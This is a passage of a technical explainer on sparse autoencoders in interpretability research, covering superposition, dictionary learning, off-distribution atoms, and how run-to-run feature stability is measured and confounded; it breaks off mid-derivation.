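# Off-distribution dictionary atoms in sparse autoencoders and the instability of learned features

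## Sparse autoencoders and features that change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list it learned during training. The directions are called atoms, and the list is called the dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, treat atoms as candidate concepts. One atom might correspond to legal citations and another to rabbit ears.

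Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same data with a different random seed produces a partly different dictionary. One of several competing explanations is geometric. Ordinary training does nothing to keep an atom close to the activations it helps describe, and an atom far from the data (an off-distribution atom) may have more room to end up in a different position in another run.

### Activations and superposition

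Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one patch of an image is called an activation. It has a fixed length $d$, so it is a point in $d$-dimensional space. For DINOv2, a vision model common in this literature, $d$ is 768, and each image yields 196 activations, one per patch in a 14 by 14 grid. The 1.28 million images in the ImageNet dataset give about 250 million points. In language models, researchers often collect activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

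Some of the $d$ entries, or neurons, respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first stated the idea in full in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. If there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one feature, which is the pigeonhole argument of *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

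A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent far more than $d$ features, though they will interfere with each other somewhat. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two sparse features are rarely present together.

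*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features are stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$. $h$ is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. A readout that clips negative values to zero recovers both features unless both are present and cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$, or once in ten thousand inputs if $p$ is 1%. A purely linear readout does much worse, and never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features become. Three features can be stored in a plane the same way, along directions 120° apart. The clipped readout is exact when one feature is present, but if all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, the same result as when none is present.

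Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

It is less clear how far this carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Neurons with several meanings are weak evidence for it, since they can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. A feature also need not be a single direction. For example, researchers have found days of the week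 laid out in a circle. SAEs assume both superposition and single-direction features, and an SAE returns a dictionary whether or not these assumptions hold.

### How an SAE encodes and decodes

Suppose that activations really are sparse sums of many directions. Recovering the directions then means finding a dictionary $D$ with $m$ atoms, where $m$ is larger than $d$, and for each activation $x$ a short list of weights on those atoms. The weights form the code, $z$. An SAE computes the code with an encoder, normally a single layer:

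$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b)$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ a learned vector, and $\sigma$ a simple function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder then multiplies the code by the dictionary:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = zD = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i D_i$$

Each row $D_i$ is one atom. Many versions also add a constant offset, which doesn't affect what follows. If an SAE has 3,840 atoms and the code has 32 nonzero entries, it represents 768 numbers with 32 weights and the indices of 32 atoms, which is useful only if those atoms mean something.

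Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to reduce a loss. In the older design the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - zD\|_2^2 + \alpha \|z\|_1$$

The squared distance measures how poorly the sum approximates the activation. The L1 penalty, $\|z\|_1$, adds up the absolute values of the code entries, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it.

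Training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by halving every code entry and doubling the length of every atom. Researchers prevent this by fixing each atom's length at one. The penalty still reduces entries that ought to be large, a bias called shrinkage.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It computes $a = xW_{\text{enc}} + b$, keeps the $k$ largest entries, and sets the rest to zero:

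$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The basic loss then contains only reconstruction error, so the experimenter has no $\alpha$ to tune. The experimenter instead picks $k$ directly, commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues.

In both designs, the loss depends on the dictionary only through the product $zD$, which is a weighted sum of atoms. Training compares this sum with the activation, but never an individual atom, so each atom has a fixed length but may point in any direction.

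### The dictionary-learning family

The idea of describing data with a few entries from a long learned list is decades older than SAEs. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers decomposed natural images this way and compared the pieces with the responses of cells in the visual cortex, and from signal processing. Fel and others later pointed out that most methods for extracting concepts from neural networks solve one problem under different constraints. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, start from this observation. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their codes as the rows of $Z$. Every method in the family then looks for

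$$\min_{Z,\,D} \|X - ZD\|_F^2$$

which is the total squared error over the dataset. The constraints make the difference:

| Method | Constraint | What an atom is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | the mean of one cluster of activations |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | the atoms are perpendicular and of length one, $DD^{\top} = I$ | an axis along which the centred activations vary strongly |
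| Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) | $Z \geq 0$ and $D \geq 0$ | an additive part with no negative entries |
| SAE | an encoder computes $Z$, with few nonzero entries per row | any direction |

PCA can return at most $d$ atoms, which is too few if superposition holds. K-means can return any number of atoms, but it describes each activation with exactly one. Plain NMF requires nonnegative data, so researchers studying neural networks use variants that allow negative entries.

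An SAE's encoder produces a code in one pass, whereas many older methods solve a new optimisation problem for each data point. SAEs also train in batches with standard deep learning tools, and they reconstruct well. Fel and colleagues report that on DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms and matched sparsity, a TopK SAE explained about 90% of the variance in the activations, against 67% and 55% for two relatives of NMF. But in the same comparison, the older methods' dictionaries changed much less from run to run than the SAE's did.

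A k-means atom is an average of activations, so it always lies within their convex hull. An SAE's atom has no such constraint, and Fel and colleagues reasonably suspected that this makes the learned features change between training runs.

### Span, conic hull and convex hull

"Leaving the data" needs a definition. Three sets are useful here, and all of them consist of weighted sums of activations. They differ in which weights $v$ they allow:

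$$\text{span}(X) = \{vX : v \in \mathbb{R}^n\}$$

$$\text{cone}(X) = \{vX : v \geq 0\}$$

$$\text{conv}(X) = \{vX : v \geq 0,\ \textstyle\sum_i v_i = 1\}$$

The span allows any weights. The conic hull allows only nonnegative weights, and the convex hull also requires them to sum to one, so its members are weighted averages.

If three activations lie at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), their convex hull is the filled triangle with those corners. Their conic hull is the infinite wedge between the rays from the origin through (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their span is the whole plane. The point (4, 4) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 3), so it lies in the wedge but outside the triangle. The point (1, −1) is half of (3, 1) minus half of (1, 3). It needs a negative weight, so it lies in the span but in neither hull. An ordinary SAE can have an atom in the direction of any of these points.

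The length of an atom matters less than the picture suggests. The code rescales atoms freely, so only their direction affects what an SAE can reconstruct, and every direction in the wedge also passes through the triangle. (Divide (4, 4) by its total weight of two and you get (2, 2), on the triangle's edge.)

The position of the origin matters much more. Researchers often subtract the mean activation from the data first, as Brzozowski and Chung (2026) did in *Ablating Archetypes*. In the example the mean is (5/3, 5/3), and subtracting it leaves the three corners surrounding the origin, so their conic hull grows from a wedge to the whole plane. The conic hull of any centred dataset fills its span, because the activations sum to zero and the negative of each one equals the sum of the others. Requiring an atom to lie in the conic hull then rules out no direction in the span, and requiring it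 to lie in the convex hull limits only its length. To say that an atom of an SAE trained on centred data lies off the data, one therefore needs another measure, such as the angle between the atom and the nearest activation.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

A random seed sets a sparse autoencoder's initial weights and, in some experiments, the order of the training data. Ideally, neither would affect the result much.

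The initial weights of an SAE affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed the initial weights but kept the data and their order the same. In an SAE with 131,000 atoms trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the atoms had a counterpart in the other run. Fel and colleagues give an example from vision. They ranked the atoms of an ordinary SAE by their importance for the class "rabbit", and the second most important atom in one run had no close counterpart in another. Its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

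Fel, Lubana and colleagues write in a blog post about their paper, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), that retraining an SAE replaces almost half of its concepts with completely different ones. This is a loose reading of the paper's result, which is an average cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 between paired atoms. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the atoms survived and half vanished, but it could also mean that every atom turned by 60 degrees.

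At least in language models, atoms do fall roughly into two groups, those that reappear across training runs and those that don't. Paulo and Belrose found one cluster of atoms with close counterparts in the other run and one with poor counterparts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted how often each atom reappeared. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. The average atom reappeared in about 75% of the runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the dictionaries were an eighth of the size and the matching rule was more lenient, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

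How much this instability matters depends on what the SAE is for. Two different dictionaries can both be useful for sorting activations, but their differences need explaining if each atom is supposed to be a concept that the network itself uses. Some researchers have hoped to list *all* the features of a model and so check, for instance, that it will never lie, which presupposes a single correct list. If an auditor finds no atom associated with deception in one dictionary, but another seed would have produced one, the search has established very little. Paulo and Belrose found that many of the atoms without a counterpart had good interpretations, so they can't all be dismissed as noise. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space but not an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

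Their mathematical explanation is that the loss is nonconvex, with many local minima, and different starting points lead training into different ones. This is surely true, but it explains only why two runs *can* differ. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected these minima to share more atoms than they do.

### The hypothesis in three parts

Fel and colleagues offer a reason for the size of the disagreement, and a remedy. Their argument runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

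1. The atoms of ordinary SAEs lie off the data.
2. Their freedom to lie there is what makes them differ between runs.
3. Anchoring the atoms to the data makes the runs agree.

Whether atoms lie far from the data can be measured, but the answer may depend on the measure, as the centred triangle shows. A correlation between distance and instability isn't enough to show that one causes the other. Atoms could lie far from every activation and still end up in the same place in each training run, if the loss had one clear minimum there. They could also lie close to the data and vary between runs, since a large dataset has many points they could settle near.

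To keep atoms close to the data, Fel and colleagues built archetypal SAEs, which construct each atom as a weighted average of data points or cluster means. They report much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary runs used for comparison started from different ones. On their account, the final agreement comes mostly from the shared starting dictionary, in which case it is not evidence that distance from the data caused the instability.

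## Measuring distance from the data and agreement between runs

Testing whether distance from the data makes atoms change between runs requires a measure of distance and a measure of agreement. Researchers use several of each. Some distance measures make a correct atom look far from the data, and some measures can improve together for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

### Five senses of "near the data"

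An atom is near the data in the narrowest sense if it points in almost the same direction as some activation. In wider senses, it is near if its direction lies in the activations' convex hull, conic hull, or span. The convex and conic hulls contain the same directions, so those two senses are equivalent for an atom.

The span is seldom informative, because as few as 768 activations can span a 768-dimensional space. An atom can lie outside the span only if the data occupy fewer dimensions than the space has. The hulls are more restrictive, but subtracting the mean from the data makes the conic hull fill the span, as in the triangle example.

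An atom's cosine similarity with its nearest activation doesn't show how densely activations surround it, because an atom can point exactly along one unusual activation and have no others nearby. To measure density, one could average the atom's cosine similarity with its hundred nearest activations. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured neighbor crowding, the mean cosine similarity between an atom and the ten nearest atoms in its own dictionary. This is different from the density of activations, since an atom with many atoms around it need not have many activations around it.

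### The OOD score

Fel and colleagues use the narrowest sense. Their out-of-distribution score, or OOD score, is

$$\text{OOD}(D) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(D_i, X_j)$$

where $D_i$ is an atom and $X_j$ an activation. For each atom, one finds the activation with the highest cosine similarity, averages these values over the dictionary, and subtracts the average from one. The score is 0 if every atom points exactly along some activation, and 1 if the atoms are on average at right angles to even their nearest activation. Some methods pick their atoms from among the data points and so get 0 automatically.

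Like the average similarity between two runs, this average can be the same for very different dictionaries. The score also depends on the number of activations searched. Adding activations can raise the maximum and cannot lower it, so two scores are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size.

Fel and colleagues prove one result about the score, their Proposition E.4. It concerns an archetypal atom, $D_i = \sum_j v_j X_j$, whose weights $v_j$ are nonnegative and sum to one. They assume that every activation has length one and that the activations with positive weight are at right angles to each other. Then

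$$\text{OOD}(D_i) \leq 1 - \max_j v_j$$

The proof is short. The inner product of the atom with $X_j$ is just $v_j$, because the other terms vanish. The atom's length is $\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$, so its cosine similarity with the most heavily weighted activation is $\max_j v_j / \sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}$. The denominator is at most one, which gives the bound. (Fel and colleagues describe the score in their main text as "lower-bounded", but the proposition limits it from above, which is the useful direction.)

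This guarantee is strong only when one activation dominates the average. If the largest weight is 0.8, the score is at most 0.2. If a hundred activations have equal weight, the bound is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

The assumption of right angles is unrealistic for neural activations, but a similar bound holds without it. The squared length of the atom is $\sum_j v_j \langle D_i, X_j \rangle$, a weighted average of its inner products with the activations. The largest of these inner products is at least as large as their average. Dividing by the atom's length gives

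$$\text{OOD}(D_i) \leq 1 - \|D_i\|$$

for any activations of length one. A weighted average of such vectors is long if they point in similar directions and short if they mostly cancel. An atom in the convex hull is therefore guaranteed to be close to an activation when the activations it averages agree with each other. Otherwise it may be far from all of them.

### Three atoms and their scores

Take $r$ activations of length one, all at right angles to each other, and let the atom be their average. It lies in the convex hull by construction. Its cosine similarity with each of the $r$ activations is

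$$\frac{1/r}{1/\sqrt{r}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}$$

If no other activation is closer, the atom scores $1 - 1/\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.9 for a hundred activations. So an atom can satisfy the archetypal constraint exactly and still be nearly orthogonal to all the data.

Suppose a real feature in the data always appears with 19 others, and all 20 are equally strong and perpendicular to each other. An activation containing the feature is then a sum of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length, so its cosine similarity with the feature's direction is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. An atom that matches the feature exactly therefore scores $1 - 0.22 = 0.78$.

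This correct atom also lies outside both hulls if the data are uncentred. Every activation that contains the feature also contains 19 others with positive strength, and combining activations with nonnegative weights can't cancel them. An SAE that strictly confined its atoms to the hull of these data couldn't learn the feature.

The third atom is a random direction, compared with a million activations spread evenly in all directions of a 768-dimensional space. The cosine similarity between a random direction and any one activation is roughly normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036. The largest of $n$ such values is near

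$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

which is 0.19 here, so a random direction scores about 0.81. The formula overstates the maximum slightly. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a normal quantile for a similar purpose, and for a million points that quantile gives a score of 0.83.

| Atom | Direction in the convex hull? | A real feature? | OOD score |
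|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 perpendicular activations | yes | not necessarily | 0.90 |
| Random direction among a million evenly spread activations | yes | no | 0.81 |
| Feature that always appears with 19 others | no | yes | 0.78 |

The correct atom scores about the same as the random one, though the ranking of the rows means little because the datasets differ. With 250 million evenly spread activations, as many as DINOv2 produces on ImageNet, the formula also gives a random direction a score of 0.78.

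Real features are probably easier to find than this one, because their strength varies. If the feature were ten times as strong as the 19 other active features in just one activation, its cosine similarity with that activation would be $10/\sqrt{119}$, and the correct atom would score 0.08. The OOD score of a correct atom therefore measures whether the feature ever dominates an activation, which depends on the data and has little to do with the quality of the SAE.

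An atom can also have a low score without matching a feature. An atom that copies one of the 20-feature activations scores exactly 0, but its cosine similarity with each of the 20 features is only 0.22. Such mixtures are normal under superposition, so an atom's distance from the activations is weak evidence of whether it is a feature.

### Agreement between two dictionaries

Two runs could learn identical atoms and store them in different orders, so any comparison has to pair the atoms first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Fel and colleagues define stability as the average over the pairs:

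$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\cos(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)})|$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings, and the absolute value allows a pairing to reverse an atom's sign. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the same quantity when the two dictionaries are of equal size. Brzozowski and Chung omit the absolute value and report one minus the average cosine similarity, so lower numbers mean better agreement.

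PW-MCC uses absolute values, so it counts an atom and its exact opposite as a perfect match. This can overstate agreement between runs, because the two atoms do different jobs. An SAE's code has no negative entries, so the SAE can add an atom but can't subtract it.

Dropping the one-to-one requirement gives a metric that takes less compute. It is the average, over all atoms in one dictionary, of each atom's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) use this average to measure stability in *Aligned Training*. In *Ablating Archetypes*, they use its distance form to track pairs of runs during training and reserve the Hungarian version for the final comparison.

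Nearest-neighbour matching can hide duplicates. Suppose one run learns three copies of an atom, and the other learns that atom once, plus two atoms orthogonal to it. Every atom in the first dictionary has a perfect match in the second, so the average similarity is 1. In the other direction it is 1/3, and so is the Hungarian score. In trained SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found that the two methods give the same value for the vast majority of atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the atoms counted as matched by either method were counted as matched by both.

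Instead of averaging, many researchers count the atoms whose match passes a threshold, usually 0.7. They don't all count the same thing:

- Gerasimov and colleagues count an atom as recovered in another run if its nearest neighbour there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
- Paulo and Belrose also compare encoder directions. An atom counts as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7.
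- Lim and colleagues call an atom stable if it has a match in *every* other run and unstable if it has none in any. They leave the atoms in between unlabelled.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average, the share above 0.7 and the stricter encoder-and-decoder count side by side.

Fel and colleagues also report max cosine, which by its formula is the similarity of the best-matching pair of atoms in the two dictionaries. One shared atom is enough to bring it close to 1, and all six methods they compare score above 0.99, so it is almost useless for measuring agreement between whole dictionaries.

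### What a match means

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for matching atoms, since it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If atom A matches B at 0.7 and B matches C at 0.7, A and C can be at right angles. The threshold works better in practice than this suggests, because most atoms in language-model SAEs have either a close match or only a poor one.

The averages also need to be compared with a chance baseline. Two random dictionaries of 3,840 atoms in 768 dimensions have a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.13, since each atom is matched with the best of thousands of candidates. A stability of 0.5 is well above that. Chance similarity can be much higher in low dimensions. One of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments has 16 atoms in eight dimensions, where even random dictionaries would have a PW-MCC above 0.5.

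There is fairly good evidence that two atoms with similar directions are the same *feature*. Song and colleagues matched atoms across two runs on the small language model Pythia-160m, generated an explanation for each atom, and had a language model rate the similarity of the paired explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the gap is large. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares atoms from two GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Above a cosine similarity of 0.5, the similarity of the atoms' directions closely tracks the similarity of their activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

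An average over a dictionary also depends on which atoms it includes. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, matched atoms that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.51, against 0.96 for the few that fired most. A dictionary with more rare atoms will therefore look less stable even if its common atoms agree equally well. Dead atoms, which no activation uses, can lower measured stability further. In one set of SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with $k = 256$, only 21% of the atoms fired often enough to pass the activity threshold. About 16% of these active atoms were stable, compared with 3.4% of all atoms in the dictionary.

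Atoms can match the true features even when agreement between runs is low. Song and colleagues generated synthetic data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms on it. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity, which lets several atoms fit the same feature about equally well, so different runs settle on different ones. Part of the gap also comes from how the averages are computed, because the comparison with the true features uses only the best-matching 80 atoms, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. If the 80 best-matching atoms agreed at 0.9 between runs, the other 80 would have to average 0.64 to give the overall 0.77.

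All these metrics compare atoms one to one. If two runs learn different pairs of atoms that span the same plane, the metrics count this as disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this happens on a larger scale, with atoms that rarely reappear individually still spanning much the same subspace from run to run.

### What differs between two runs

"Another run" can mean changing the decoder's starting weights, the encoder's starting weights, the order of the training batches, or the sample of data. The first two are not always independent, because many SAEs start with an encoder copied from the decoder.

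Paulo and Belrose varied only the starting weights between runs. Lim and colleagues did the same, with the encoder's starting weights copied from the decoder's. Brzozowski and Chung examined Song and colleagues' code and found that it also feeds every run the same batches in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes runs easier to match. Both runs then receive the same sequence of random fluctuations in the data, which removes one source of divergence.

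Fel and colleagues write that they changed only the random seed across four runs, and that perturbing the dataset by 5% or 10% gave a similar trend. But a seed doesn't affect every method equally. According to Brzozowski and Chung, the archetypal runs shared a starting dictionary, and the seed changed only the encoder and the batch order. The agreement metrics compare dictionaries, so encoder differences could affect the result only through the gradients during training.

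An atom that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it stays where it began unless an extra loss revives it. If two runs start from the same dictionary, any atom that stays dead throughout both will therefore match perfectly at the end.

Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, which is agreement between two dictionaries at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is the movement of two runs towards each other during training after starting with different dictionaries. Measuring stability takes one comparison at the end of training, while measuring stabilisation also requires one at the start. Runs that begin with identical dictionaries can be perfectly stable without any stabilisation, since there was no initial difference to reduce.

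Stability is enough for someone who only wants the same dictionary every time, and fixing the initialisation is a legitimate way to get it. Stabilisation matters to anyone who treats agreement between runs as a sign that the atoms are real, because it suggests that training on the data moved both runs towards the same dictionary.

### A shared mean can improve both scores

The mean of a set of activations is often far from the origin. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so when all the activations lie in roughly the same direction from it, any two of them have high cosine similarity. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all appear in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are.

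Archetypal SAEs build their atoms from centroids, which are cluster means. The mean cosine similarity between two centroids was 0.362 for a middle layer of Pythia-160m and 0.298 for DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation reduced these values to 0.002 and −0.001, so nearly all of the similarity came from the shared mean.

A simple model shows how this affects the two scores. Let $u$ be the direction of the mean, and suppose that every activation has length one and a component of 0.6 along $u$. Two training runs each learn atoms of length one with a component $a$ along $u$. The rest of each atom is unrelated to the activations and to the other run's atoms. Ignoring small chance similarities, an atom has a cosine similarity of $0.6a$ with every activation and $a^2$ with every atom in the other run.

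| Component of each atom along the mean, $a$ | OOD score | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

Across these three dictionaries, atoms nearer the data are more stable, but neither property causes the other. Both come from the mean. Removing the component along $u$ would give every row an OOD score of 1 and a stability of 0.

The offset doesn't add the same amount to every comparison. If the rest of two atoms, apart from the mean, has cosine similarity $\rho$, their total similarity is

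$$a^2 + (1 - a^2)\rho$$

With $a^2 = 0.36$, the offset raises a poor match of 0.2 to 0.49, but a good match of 0.9 only to 0.94. Brzozowski and Chung's claim that the offset makes atoms look 0.30 to 0.36 closer is therefore right for unrelated atoms but too high for well-matched ones.

The size of the offset also varies enormously between models. Simon and colleagues measured it for 454 combinations of model and layer, because they suspected it of causing dead atoms. Their measure is

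$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If activations have similar lengths, the average cosine similarity between two of them is about $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, so the average is below 0.5. For AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, $\gamma$ is about 15 and the average is above 0.99. An atom pointing along AlphaFold3's mean activation would have an OOD score of about 0.002, while conveying nothing about any particular protein.

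A nonzero mean in the data may also favour one kind of SAE over another. An archetypal SAE that builds its atoms from uncentred centroids includes the mean in them, whereas an ordinary SAE with a constant offset can store the mean there instead of in its atoms. On uncentred data, the archetypal SAE therefore gets a better OOD score and better stability even before training.

It isn't clear how far this affects Fel and colleagues' published figures. They write that they standardised the activations entry by entry, which would remove the problem because it includes subtracting the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The problem therefore affects the notebook, but the large ImageNet runs may have used other code.

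### Nearly parallel atoms

The shared mean is a special case of a more general problem. A dictionary of nearly parallel atoms looks stable whatever it has learned. If all the atoms in both runs lie within 20 degrees of one direction, any two of them are within 40 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.77. Even pairing them at random would give a high stability score, and every atom would pass the 0.7 threshold.

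Fel and colleagues report two measures that help to detect this. Coherence is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two atoms of the same dictionary, so one pair of near-duplicates is enough to raise it. The stable rank describes the whole dictionary:

$$\frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the dictionary matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It is 1 if all atoms are parallel and at most $d$ if they spread evenly. Fel and colleagues regard a low stable rank as a good sign because it suggests that the dictionary has structure. However, the stable rank would also be low if the atoms had a large component in common.

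In Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 comparison, the three methods with stability above 0.9 have stable ranks between 5 and 7, while the ordinary SAEs have stable ranks between 87 and 142. A direction shared by all atoms would produce this pattern, but if the ranks were computed on atoms of length one, it explains only a small part of the 0.93 stability reported for the relaxed archetypal SAE, whose atoms may leave the hull slightly. For atoms of length one, the mean cosine similarity over all pairs can't exceed one divided by the stable rank. This SAE has a stable rank of 5.89, so the limit is 0.17. Smaller groups of nearly parallel atoms could still contribute to its stability.

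Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear in other runs, the opposite of what they had expected. These crowded atoms might have had more chances to land near an atom in the other dictionary. To test this, they randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its atoms but destroys any correspondence with the other run. After the rotation, no atom had a match above 0.7.

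The random rotation test rules out density alone as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared mean. The rotation also turns the mean direction, which destroys any agreement the mean had created, so the test can't distinguish that agreement from real agreement. Rotating only the part of each atom perpendicular to the mean would be a better way to separate the two.

They also compared when matched atoms fire, a check that doesn't depend on directions. In SAEs with $k = 64$ trained on Pythia-70m, the median correlation between a stable atom's activations and those of its best match in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions, where accidental matches should have been most likely.

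## How training can leave an atom far from the data

Nothing in an ordinary SAE's loss keeps atoms close to the activations, but that alone doesn't mean training will move them away. An atom ends up far from the data only if something pushes it there or if it stays where it was randomly initialized. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues propose such a push, derived from the gradient of the reconstruction error.

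### The out-of-data term

Gradient descent changes the dictionary in proportion to

$$\Delta D = Z^{\top}X - Z^{\top}ZD$$

Each row of $Z^{\top}X$ is a sum of activations weighted by one atom's code entries. Because the weights are nonnegative, this term pulls the atom towards the conic hull of the data, and Fel and colleagues call it data-anchored. They call $Z^{\top}ZD$ the out-of-data term and argue that it makes the dictionary drift away from the data, because it depends on how code entries vary together and on the dictionary's random initialization. They tentatively suggest that this term could dominate in high dimensions, which could explain both the poor OOD scores of ordinary SAEs and their sensitivity to the seed.

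One can check this by splitting every atom into a part inside the span of the data and a part outside it, $D_{\text{out}}$. The activations have no outside part, so the first term doesn't affect $D_{\text{out}}$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step gives

$$D_{\text{out}} \leftarrow (I - \eta Z^{\top}Z)\,D_{\text{out}}$$

Because $Z^{\top}Z$ has no negative eigenvalues, $D_{\text{out}}$ can shrink but never grow in total if the learning rate is small enough for training to be stable. For an atom that always fires alone, each step multiplies the outside part by $1 - \eta\sum_n z_n^2$, where $z_n$ is the atom's code entry for activation $n$. This decay comes from the out-of-data term, which is the only term that removes what lies outside the span.

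There are two exceptions. A dead atom's code entries are all zero, so it doesn't decay. And if several atoms always fire in the same proportions, their outside parts can cancel in every reconstruction and therefore persist.

The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps can leave the span. But the optimum itself has no outside part, at least under an L1 penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies an idealised SAE whose encoder always finds the best code. Up to the lengths of the atoms, the best dictionary for given codes is

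$$D = (\lambda I + \bar{Z}^{\top}\bar{Z})^{-1}\bar{Z}^{\top}\bar{X}$$

where the bars mean that the average has been subtracted and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Every atom is a linear combination of centred activations, so it lies in their span.

In practice the span is usually the whole space, so the atom has no part outside it that could drift. Fel and colleagues also make too strong a claim about the seed when they write that the second term depends on it entirely. The first term depends on the seed too, because the codes come from a randomly initialised encoder.

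The two terms together equal $Z^{\top}(X - ZD)$, the reconstruction error weighted by the codes, so they are not really separate forces. If the second term is larger than the first, the reconstruction has overshot, and the next step reduces it.

### Subtracting the other atoms

The gradient can still push an atom out of the conic hull. For atom $i$, the update is

$$\Delta D_i = \sum_n z_{ni}\Big(x_n - \sum_{j \neq i} z_{nj}D_j\Big) - \Big(\sum_n z_{ni}^2\Big)D_i$$

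The first bracket is an activation minus the contributions of the other atoms that fire with atom $i$. Training moves atom $i$ towards a weighted sum of these remainders. A remainder can point outside the conic hull even when every activation and every other atom lies inside it, because subtracting an atom gives it a negative weight. Fel and colleagues are therefore right that correlations between code entries matter.

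Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, point out that once the encoder is fixed, finding the best decoder is ordinary linear regression. Leaving out the constant offset, and assuming that no atom's codes are a combination of the others', the solution is

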